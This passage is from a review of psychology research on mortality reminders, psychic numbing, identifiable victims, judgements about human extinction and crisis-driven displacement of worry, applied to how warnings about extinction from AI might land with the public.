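| Chatard and colleagues, everyone | 7 | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 against |
| Chatard and colleagues, white, American-born and strongly identifying | 7 | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 in favour |
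| Hoogeveen and colleagues, everyone | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 against |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, white, American-born and strongly identifying | 9 | 272 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 against |

Chatard and colleagues had a fair point about the plan, but their strictest rules keep only about a tenth of the participants. The estimate for those 225 people is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 0.37. Hoogeveen and colleagues also tried 45 combinations of rules. Only two favoured an effect, with Bayes factors of 1.5 and 1.7, which are close to no evidence.

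An earlier version of the reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), estimated effect sizes between 0.03 and 0.18 and concluded that effects this small make the whole field's studies "uninformative." That conclusion is harsh, but it follows from the sample sizes required. A researcher needs about 485 people in each group, roughly 20 times the usual number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.18.

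Sætrevik and Sjåstad preregistered two replications. The first took place in a Norwegian laboratory in 2015 with 101 psychology students, who wore heart-rate monitors. The students judged essays for and against Norway, and essays on whether the country should protect or restrict democratic rights after a terrorist attack. Defending democratic rights expresses a cultural value without hostility to outsiders, so the essays on rights tested whether reminders of death strengthen people's values in general or only make them more hostile. The study found neither effect. On patriotism, the average gap between the two essays was 2.3 points in the death group and 2.4 in the toothache group. Heart-rate variability, which the researchers used as a possible sign of stress, did not differ significantly between the groups either.

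In the second experiment, 784 Americans took part online, and the gaps were 1.15 and 1.17 points. The effect on patriotism did not depend on political orientation, as it would have if reminders of death had made conservatives more patriotic and liberals less so, leaving the average unchanged. People also said how they would share a million-dollar lottery prize. The theory suggests that a reminder of death should make people more generous beyond their family, because generosity helps others remember them. But those who had written about death offered slightly less to friends and charities.

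Treger and colleagues reported five more studies that failed to find the effect, and the pooled results did not differ significantly from zero. None of the five was preregistered. However, the researchers had set out to build on the effect, so prior scepticism is unlikely to explain the failures. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes an attempt to replicate an experiment that did not use national essays. In the original, people who answered questions about their death gave higher ratings to an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. The replication found no such effect.

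### Do people push thoughts of death away?

These replications tested whether people defend their worldview. A reminder of death could still affect what comes to mind, which matters more for avoidance. The theory holds that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts return once they stop. If so, people should have fewer death-related thoughts immediately after a reminder than a few minutes later.

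Rife and colleagues tested this in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with about 3,400 students after exclusions. Half the students wrote about death and half about dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it. In one version of the task, they filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be completed as words related to death. For example, COFF _ _ could be "coffee" or "coffin," and SK _ _ L could be "skill" or "skull." In the other version, they made five words from a set of letters.

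Writing about death made students think about it more. On average, they completed 0.17 more fragments with death-related words than the control group, or about one extra word for every six people. But those who read the hotel article first completed 0.20 fewer than those who began the task immediately. The version with freely formed words showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Thoughts of death were strongest immediately and then faded, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

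An earlier meta-analysis found more death-related thoughts after longer delays, so the evidence conflicts. Rife and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they preregistered a single procedure and used it in every laboratory. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on their work, argues that terror management researchers adopted the suppression account after the fact to explain why they often found effects only after a delay.

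Rife and colleagues consider the more ordinary explanation that writing about almost any subject makes related words easier to think of for a while, and death may be no exception. They also suggest that the writing task may remind people of death too weakly to cause worldview defence, which would reconcile their result with the failed replications. But this wouldn't explain the large effects reported in earlier experiments, most of which used the same task. It would also make the theory less relevant to AI. If several minutes spent describing one's own death is too weak a reminder, a news story about AI that mentions extinction in passing probably is too.

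The data come from roughly the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when students in both groups may already have been thinking about death. This could have narrowed the difference between the groups, but it doesn't easily explain why death-related words became less common after the hotel article. A more serious limitation is that the word task measures which words come to mind, not whether people want to stop thinking about death. Someone might complete "coffin" easily and still close an article about a fatal disease. To test that, researchers would have to offer people more information and record who declined it.

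### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Most of the new replications used patriotic essays, while the older experiments measured many other things as well. *Managing the terror of publication bias* is a broader assessment that covers between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. The reviewers used several statistical methods to detect different signs of missing or adjusted results. A *selection model* estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish a result when it isn't significant, and corrects the average for this. A *p-curve* uses only the significant results. Many of their *p*-values should be well below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, if the effect is real, but they tend to cluster just below 0.05 if researchers tried different analyses until one worked.

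The methods often disagreed. The reviewers concluded that some of the studies reflect nonzero effects, but that the effects vary greatly and many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning new replications to expect *r* = 0.18, but this doesn't mean that every kind of death reminder has an effect of that size. They also recommended following expert guidance strictly, although the laboratories that had such guidance in *Many Labs 4* did no better than the others.

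The large replications with patriotic essays are better evidence on those essays than the older literature because the researchers fixed their plans in advance and reported failures. Their results suggest the effect is close to zero, at least in the populations they tested. Reminders of death may still change other attitudes or work in other circumstances, but nobody can yet reliably say which attitudes or circumstances.

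### Reminders of death and climate attitudes

Climate researchers have long worried that frightening messages make people deny the problem. Smith, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality management and climate action*, reviewed research on death reminders and climate beliefs. They warn that messages strongly associated with death could provoke unintended reactions, and note that climate information can trigger denial, scepticism and increased consumption. They urge environmental researchers to use terror management methods more often. Given the failed replications, anyone who does so should first check that the methods work.

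Gerber and Anaki (2024), in *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, tested whether a reminder of death changes climate denial and whether the effect depends on timing. They cite an earlier experiment in which people reminded of death planned to use more sun lotion if asked immediately, but less if asked after a delay. The theory explains the first response as a practical attempt to stay alive, and the second as an attempt to look attractive and so protect self-esteem. By analogy, Gerber and Anaki expected climate denial to fall in everyone at first and then rise among Republicans, because climate policy threatens values such as free markets.

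The researchers recruited 219 American Democrats and Republicans online. Participants answered 15 true-or-false questions about death, such as whether they were very much afraid to die, instead of writing about it. A control group answered similar questions about pain. Both groups then filled in a questionnaire on climate denial, either at once or after a five-minute word puzzle. Among those who filled it in at once, the average score on a six-point scale was 3.37 after the death questions and 3.69 after the pain questions (*p* = 0.033).

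The drop in denial fits their prediction, but terror management theory could have explained a rise just as well, because denying a danger is also one of the defences it predicts while people have death on their minds. The result suggests that a reminder of death need not make people reject a threat, although it comes from one study with about 110 people in the relevant comparison.

The evidence of a later rise among Republicans is much weaker. After the puzzle, Republicans in the death group scored 4.01 and those in the pain group 3.41, but this comparison involved only 49 people. The result for Republicans was significant only after Gerber and Anaki adjusted for self-reported political activity. Participants had reported their activity after the questions about death, and those questions could have affected what they reported. The difference in pattern between the parties was far from significant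 (*p* = 0.359).

The control group's answers give another reason for doubt. Before any adjustment, Republicans who had answered questions about pain scored 3.95 on denial if they filled in the questionnaire at once and 3.38 if they did the puzzle first. The theory gives no reason to expect a word puzzle to reduce denial. If that drop was due to chance, much of the apparent rise in the death group was too. Gerber and Anaki describe the finding as preliminary and call for larger studies.

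### Extinction, and what the theory can say about AI

Nearly all of these experiments reminded people of their own death, not of the end of humanity. Reminders of extinction might provoke stronger defences, because extinction would also destroy people's sources of symbolic immortality. But the theory also supports the opposite prediction. Defending a culture comforts people because they expect it to outlast them, so it should comfort them less if they expect it to disappear.

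Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) tested this in *Apocalypse Now* by showing people an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video and combining the videos with a reminder of death. Thoughts of death came to mind most easily for people who had both the apocalyptic video and the reminder, yet these people defended their worldview less. Rihs and colleagues conclude that thoughts of extinction make symbolic immortality less useful as a defence. If they are right, an extinction warning could make people think about death without making them defend their politics more strongly. But their conclusion depends on changes in worldview defence, which researchers in much larger projects have struggled to produce, and it applies to people who had also just thought about their own death.

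Treger and colleagues asked about extinction more directly. In one of their studies, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, 55 about their own death and 41 about dental pain, while 60 imagined losing all their friends and family. The extinction group's responses did not differ significantly from those of the dental pain group. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about *d* = 0.6 or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest one. In an additional analysis that adjusted for age, people who had written about extinction judged an anti-American author more harshly than those who had written about their own death (*p* = 0.045). This contradicts the result of Rihs and colleagues, but it was one of many analyses, some of which would be significant by chance.

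No published experiment appears to have applied these methods to AI, for example by reminding people of death and then measuring their views on AI safety. Research on extinction in general is also at an early stage. In May 2025 the research institute ORI began a project on public views of human extinction, which includes tests of messages. ORI's *The End of the World* calls the existing literature "scanty."

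Even so, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses terror management theory to argue that messages about death often fail because people minimise, avoid or reject them. For this to apply to AI, a warning about AI must make people think of their own death, they must then suppress the thought or defend their worldview, and this reaction must make them less willing to engage with the subject or support safety rules. The experiment by Rihs and colleagues gives some support to the first step. The best evidence on suppression is against it, and the best evidence on worldview defence shows little or no effect. Nobody has tested the last step, and the theory implies that people who distrust large companies might become more supportive of safety rules.

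A rough calculation shows how much a defensive reaction could matter if it occurred. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Suppose degrees of support follow a bell curve, and a warning of extinction lowers everyone's support by *d* = 0.17, the top of the *Many Labs 4* interval. The share in favor would fall to about 82%. If the shift were 0.37, it would fall to about 76%. A campaign might care about a loss of that size, but a large majority would still support the standards. The fall would be smaller if some people reacted in the opposite direction.

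The theory is therefore a poor reason to avoid mentioning extinction. Campaigners may have better reasons, such as evidence that audiences find the claim implausible or feel helpless after hearing it, but they would need to test actual messages to establish this. One small survey suggests that people don't always reject the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people at a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. But attendance was voluntary, so people inclined to avoid the subject had probably stayed away.

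## Experiments on large numbers, single victims and extinction

If theories of numbing are right, people need no defence against the thought of human extinction, because eight billion deaths produce little feeling. Psychologists have tested these theories mostly with wars, refugees and sick children. More recently they have asked people how bad extinction would be, and numbing alone does not explain the answers.

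### How researchers measure numbing

One method is to ask people how large different losses of life seem to them and fit a curve to their answers. The usual curve is the simple model of numbing, *F* = *N*^α. Here *F* is how bad *N* deaths seem, and a lower α means stronger numbing. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite a study of death tolls in wars in which α was 0.32. For comparison, some experiments on perceived brightness found an exponent of 0.5.

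| Deaths | *F* if α = 1 | *F* if α = 0.5 | *F* if α = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 19 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,443 | 1,476 |

With an exponent of 0.5, 10,000 deaths seem only ten times as bad as 100. Extinction seems 894 times as bad as 10,000 deaths, although it kills 800,000 times as many people. With an exponent of 0.32, extinction seems only 77 times as bad as 10,000 deaths.

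The curve assumes that only the number of deaths in a disaster matters, and that the same exponent holds from one death to eight billion. The last row of the table therefore extrapolates far beyond any real disaster. On this curve, the last person's death adds almost nothing, even though that death makes humanity extinct.

The exponent also depends on how the losses are presented. In the war study, it rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when the same losses were given as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, so people responded almost in proportion to the numbers. The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so raising a toll from 5 to 50 moves it past many others, while raising it from 50,000 to 500,000 moves it past hardly any. If he is right,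 extinction and a catastrophe that killed a billion people might seem about equally bad, because both would rank above every disaster people know of.

### The same lives saved in a small or a large camp

A second method keeps the number of lives saved constant and varies how many people are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials in a small country choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

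If everyone in the camps were at risk and α were 0.5, saving 4,500 people would reduce *F* from 104.9 to 80.6 in the small camp, a gain of 24.3, but the gain in the large camp would be 4.5. The students did prefer the small-camp programme slightly. When they rated each programme against others for roads and jobs on a scale from −6 to 6, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers asked them directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 42% had no preference.

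In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane that purified enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. They chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% when it was large. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since "a life is a life" however many other people remain in danger. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still calls the pattern incoherent, because people fiercely protect a life when it is the only one at risk but value it less when it is one of many.

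The details of the second experiment fit the curve less well. In the large camps, the plane raised the share of sick people with clean water from 5% to 7% (early aid) or from 93% to 95% (late aid). With an exponent of 0.5, late aid should seem about four times as valuable as early aid, because it comes where the curve is steep. But the students rated late aid only about half a point higher on a nine-point scale, and the gap was no larger in the large camps than in the small ones. They seem to have responded mainly to the proportion of the problem the plane would solve.

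Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a third experiment, students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the same students saw the treatments' expected results side by side, only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved.

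Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two refugee experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The experiment with the planes gave the original result both times. The experiment in which students had compared each camp with an unrelated programme gave the opposite result all three times, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp. A general weakening of feeling should have produced the same preference in both designs.

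Even where the preference for small camps is real, it may not make people indifferent to extinction. A measure that prevents extinction saves everyone at risk, so people who care about the proportion saved should find it attractive if they believe it would work.

### One child or many

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will pay to save a particular person but care much less about deaths that appear only in statistics. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. It is hard to isolate because a name and a photograph also give donors information about the victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed this information and found that people cared more about a victim who had already been selected than about one who had not yet been selected, even though they knew nothing about either. One explanation, which links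 the effect to the refugee experiments, is that an identified victim is a group of one, so helping her solves the whole problem.

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tried to correct people's tendency to give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones by teaching them about it. Donors then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. If this finding were reliable, it would suggest that telling people they neglect large numbers might fail to raise their concern about extinction.

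But later evidence for the effect is weak. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 results and found an average of *r* = 0.05, or a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, or when an appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. The largest experiment, with 12,802 people, found an *r* of 0.004. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the average for publication bias, it fell to 0.002.

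Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication of the 2007 research. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the confidence interval excluded anything above 0.3%. Field experiments have also failed to find the effect, according to a review of research on giving described in Lake's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (2026).

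*Compassion fade* is Slovic's more drastic version of numbing, in which people feel less and donate less as the number of victims grows, even when they see a picture of each one. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to a hungry girl called Rokia, a boy called Moussa, or both. On average, they offered 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair. In the next experiment, 168 students gave real money, and the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor. That difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 107 students gave an average of 24.9 kronor to one child and 23.4 to two.

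Västfjäll and colleagues also found that the muscles used to smile were more active when students looked at one child than at two. This activity is a measure of pleasant feelings, such as the warmth of helping, and is weak evidence about fear. The students were also deciding about strangers. Human extinction would kill the students and their families too, so an experiment on charity may be a poor guide to how they would feel about extinction.

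*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, supports compassion fade on average. However, according to the review that Lake describes, averages based only on published studies are probably too high, and a large replication of an influential early experiment adds to this concern. The original, *The identified victim effect* (2005), found that identifying a sick child increased donations when there was one child but not when there were eight. The replication, with 1,835 Americans, found no effect of identification or number. People offered about $3 out of a hypothetical $5 in nearly every version, but many offered the full $5, which could have hidden a difference.

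The best-supported claim is therefore that people often don't care much more about eight children than about one. There is little reliable evidence that they care less. This weakens the case for building an AI campaign around one identifiable victim, although only experiments can settle whether such campaigns work.

Psychologists also disagree about why feelings might fade. Some argue that people expect a large group of victims to overwhelm them, so they suppress their feelings in advance, which would make numbing a kind of avoidance. In their experiments, only people who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion as the number of victims rose. Other researchers dispute this and think emotion simply responds poorly to quantity.

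### Is extinction worse than losing most of humanity?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that going from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because only extinction rules out all future generations. He predicted that most people would disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction in Britain and the United States. They replaced 99% with 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible, and gave participants these outcomes:

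- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants first ranked the outcomes. In the British control group, 83% put A first and C last. Participants who gave this ranking then said whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. The researchers counted those who chose B and C as finding extinction "uniquely bad." Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose B and C.

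Other participants, assigned at random, received one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. The third kept the original outcomes but included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, noting that humanity could recover from B but not from C. In the last, humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way," without war, crime or depression.

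| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the original version were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans (*p* = 0.059). The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order, and this group was larger in some versions than in others, which could distort the comparison. But including everyone in the British sample gives similar results: 19% for the original, 38 to 40% for the zebra, sterility and reminder versions, and 67% for the good future version.

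Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the original version of the question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that answers to the question are related to what people do, though people may also learn to think this way after joining a community concerned with existential risk.

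### Unable to feel the difference, or a different moral view

The majority's answer doesn't show that people are numb to the difference between a terrible disaster and the end of humanity, because someone who feels every death equally would give the same answer. If the world has 8 billion people, outcome B kills 6.4 billion and outcome C kills another 1.6 billion. That person would therefore find the difference between A and B four times as great as the difference between B and C. Someone with a numbing exponent of 0.5 would also find the first difference greater, by a ratio of about eight and a half to one.

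The results for zebras are more informative because they do not fit a power curve. The British participants were almost twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad for zebras as for people. On a power curve, only the proportions matter, so the ratio should be the same for both. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences also changed many answers, although the number of deaths stayed the same.

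Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for human victims that they focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future that would be lost. On their explanation, people care less about the individual deaths when the victims are zebras, so the loss of the species stands out. This would be almost the reverse of numbing, because the neglect would come from strong feeling for the victims. The experiments measured judgements, not feelings, so this explanation remains an inference.

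Alternatively, people may hold a different moral view. Someone may believe that a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to those who suffer and die, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. That person would consider extinction somewhat worse than losing 80% of humanity because it kills more people, but would not count the loss of future generations as a further harm. This view is coherent and some philosophers defend it. Stronger feelings or better attention would not change it.

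The British results suggest that both explanations apply, to different people. The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher with the reminder than without it, so roughly a quarter had probably not thought about the long-term future and gave it great weight once they did. Half of those who got the reminder still held the majority view. Some of them may hold the other moral view, while others may doubt that humanity would recover or that its future would be worth having. When participants read that humanity would recover and have a wonderful future, which addressed those doubts, 23% still did not find extinction uniquely bad. They are the most likely to hold the other moral view firmly.

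These estimates are rough because people may have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. The version with the good future also added to outcome C that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever," so some participants may have responded to the loss of existing knowledge and culture rather than of future lives.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, however, those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (*r* = 0.51). In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert concludes that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most have never thought much about it. Polls about extinction may therefore record opinions that people form as they answer.

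### Thinking extinction bad without putting it first

Most people think human extinction would be bad, though not uniquely bad. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78% said it would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample agreed. Between 21% and 27% called it neither good nor bad, and up to 9% called it good. These minorities are substantial, but their views cannot explain why everyone else also gives extinction low priority.

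The priority people give to preventing extinction, like the priority they give to AI in election polls, depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general." When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

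Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. By their own standards, most participants were right to put other issues first, which looks like deliberate prioritisation. But the thresholds show little sensitivity to the number of people at risk. If only expected deaths mattered, someone who would give top priority to a 10% risk of everyone in a city of one million dying would also give it to a risk of about 1 in 80,000 that all 8 billion people would die.

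The researchers tried to make this comparison vivid by asking some of 1,000 Americans about a city of one million before asking about the world. With the city question, the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But people's priorities barely changed when they then divided limited resources between extinction prevention and five current issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current issue) to 3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

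In another experiment, 568 Americans either took no course or took a 10–15 minute course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, which was meant to show why small risks can matter. The course didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale, people who had received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a far larger gap than either intervention produced. The two experiments used different samples, but they also asked different questions before this measure. Participants in the first had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, while those in the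 second had been estimating how likely extinction was. Even if a lesson in arithmetic does not change people's priorities, priorities that vary this much between two similar surveys may be less fixed than they seem.

Hopelessness about the risk itself doesn't seem to explain the low ranking. In one sample, 92% of participants said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But when another sample rated how far different actors could meaningfully reduce it, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and typical individual citizens only 3.0. Many people apparently think the risk of extinction can be reduced but doubt that they could do much about it themselves.

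## Surveys taken before and after a new crisis

If people have a finite pool of worry, each new crisis should reduce their concern about distant dangers. Since 2008, a recession, a pandemic and a war have each given millions of people a new worry. Most of the evidence concerns climate change, because pollsters were already asking about it before each crisis.

### The 2008 recession

Concern about climate change fell during the recession. Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming dropped from 71% to 57%, and the share who thought it was a very serious problem dropped from 44% to 35%. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, investigated whether unemployment was responsible.

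They used two national surveys, one of 2,189 people in October 2008 and one of a different 1,001 people around the start of 2010. They matched each person with the unemployment rate in their state. For every percentage point that unemployment rose, the share who thought global warming was happening fell by about 3.4 points. The average unemployment rate rose by 3.6 points between the surveys, which implies a fall of about 12 points, close to the drop Pew recorded. Higher unemployment also went with less support for regulating carbon dioxide.

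Pollsters asked Californians to name the most important issue facing the state. Kahn and Kotchen estimated that a rise in unemployment of about three percentage points would more than halve the share naming the environment, which was already under 2%. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal published similar findings in 2012, and Marasco, Romano and Sotis cite their work as evidence that unemployment strongly reduces climate concern.

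The estimates from both sets of surveys assume that nothing else important changed between one survey and the next. If some other event lowered belief in global warming across the country, the estimates would include that drop in the effect of unemployment. To check this, Kahn and Kotchen allowed for a shift in opinion common to all places, then tested whether belief fell further where unemployment rose further. In both the national and the Californian data, the link was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that unemployment rose too evenly across the states to leave much to compare. If so, the surveys can't separate the effect of the recession from that of anything else that happened nationwide. Only their analysis of internet searches, which measure attention rather than worry, still found less interest in global warming where unemployment rose after allowing for national changes.

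Panel surveys are better suited to the question. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz analysed a panel of about 1,000 Americans who answered in both 2008 and 2011. According to E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, local unemployment, falling house prices and the harm people said the recession had done them did not significantly reduce their concern about climate change. But support for climate policy fell among people whose members of Congress had voted against environmental measures. Mildenberger thinks people took their cue from politicians. The influence could also run the other way, since politicians follow their voters, but neither explanation depends on people having a limited capacity for worry.

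Kenny's *Environmental protection preferences under strain* (2017) followed 623 people in New Zealand who answered the same question in 2002, 2005 and late 2008, by which time a long boom had turned into a recession. They placed themselves on a seven-point scale that ran from safeguarding incomes first to protecting the environment even if incomes fell considerably. Because the question sets the two against each other, it should make displacement easy to find. Priority for the environment did decline, but neither a gloomier view of the economy nor a worse household budget explained it. The 2002 and 2005 questionnaires contained a labelling mistake, and the people who most favoured the environment were more likely to drop out, though Kenny weighted the answers to correct for the dropout.

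The recession is a weak example of displacement, although it has long been the standard one. Climate concern fell while unemployment rose, but the people most affected by the recession were not consistently the ones whose concern fell.

### COVID-19

In the British panel that Evensen and colleagues surveyed in April 2019 and June 2020, people's views of how serious climate change was barely changed, although the pandemic had threatened their health and incomes within weeks and should have crowded out other worries even more. Three of four measures of perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.09). Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly.

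In the June survey, about three months into lockdown, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33% said COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, the figures were 42% and 43%. Asking about "the future" probably favoured climate change, much as future-oriented wording leads more people to name the environment as the most important problem. People can also worry less about climate change while still thinking it as serious as before.

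Wildfires in Australia and large climate protests took place between the surveys, and they may have raised concern enough to hide a fall caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about these events and found no significant correlation between their answers and changes in perceived seriousness. This makes a hidden fall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, asked a panel of 7,998 Norwegians how worried they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and again in January 2021. Worry fell slightly. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

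In a subsample of 2,065 people, the correlation between fear that a relative would catch COVID-19 and this fall in climate worry was only 0.03. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a correlation of 0.1. If the pandemic had caused the fall by using up people's worry, climate worry should have fallen most among those most afraid of the virus. People born in 1980 or later also showed no significant fall, although they feared infection about as much as most older people did.

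Of the COVID-19 surveys, this one comes closest to the test that displacement requires, but it has limitations. The researchers looked only at fear of infection, so their analysis would not identify people who had stopped worrying about the climate because they feared losing their jobs. They also measured that fear only once, ten months into the pandemic, when few respondents were very worried about catching the virus themselves. Changes in the answer to a single question are also noisy, which makes any correlation with them look weaker than it is.

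*Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) uses a large German household survey that was already under way in the first weeks of the pandemic, when alarm was growing fastest. On 18 March 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel warned the country on television that the virus was the greatest challenge since the Second World War. The study compares people interviewed in the 20 days before the address with those interviewed in the 20 days after it, about 7,700 in all. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so a sudden jump in worry at that date is probably due to the address or the news around it.

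Worry about the national economy and worry about personal finances each rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Worry about climate change rose by 0.07 and worry about environmental protection by 0.06, though both of these increases later faded. The estimates for health, immigration, peace and social cohesion were smaller than those for the economy, and none was statistically significant. All eight estimates were positive, so if total worry were fixed, worries outside these eight would have had to fall.

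Berazneva and colleagues suggest that worry might still be limited if people rank their concerns and drop lesser ones before climate change. If so, the lesser concerns should have fallen, but concern about immigration, peace and social cohesion, all obvious candidates, did not. Berazneva and colleagues also suggest that people saw the pandemic and climate change as connected, which fits the results better.

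Sisco and colleagues asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much attention they paid to climate change, terrorism, economic problems and other threats, and how much they worried about each. The researchers also tracked the news and Twitter. Attention to climate change fell but worry did not, and a large survey that followed Americans over time gave the same result. In Britain, too, the share of tweets mentioning the climate fell by more than half, while the views of a survey panel hardly changed.

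Worry about the virus and the climate tended to rise together, a pattern that affect generalisation predicts but the idea of a finite pool of worry does not. People's belief that the two threats are related explained only part of this pattern. Some of the rest may come from people who are anxious about most things.

Results from other European countries are similar. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used two large European surveys. It found rising climate concern in several countries, according to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025).

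### The war in Ukraine and Japan's nuclear accident

*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compares survey answers from January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with answers from that autumn. The survey covered all 27 European Union countries and had 27,000 respondents. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries and stayed the same in the other eight. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, which is consistent with weak displacement. But the summer of 2022 was exceptionally hot in Europe, and the heat could have raised climate fear by different amounts in different places.

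Most people in those countries followed the war from a distance, but Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied people living through it. They surveyed 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine by telephone in September and October 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much the war had affected their lives, and 52% chose 10. They also said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

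Among people who rated the war's impact at 10, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who rated it between 0 and 5. After adjustment for age, gender, region and type of settlement, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as high in the group hit hardest. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma destroys people's sense that the world is safe and makes other dangers easier to imagine.

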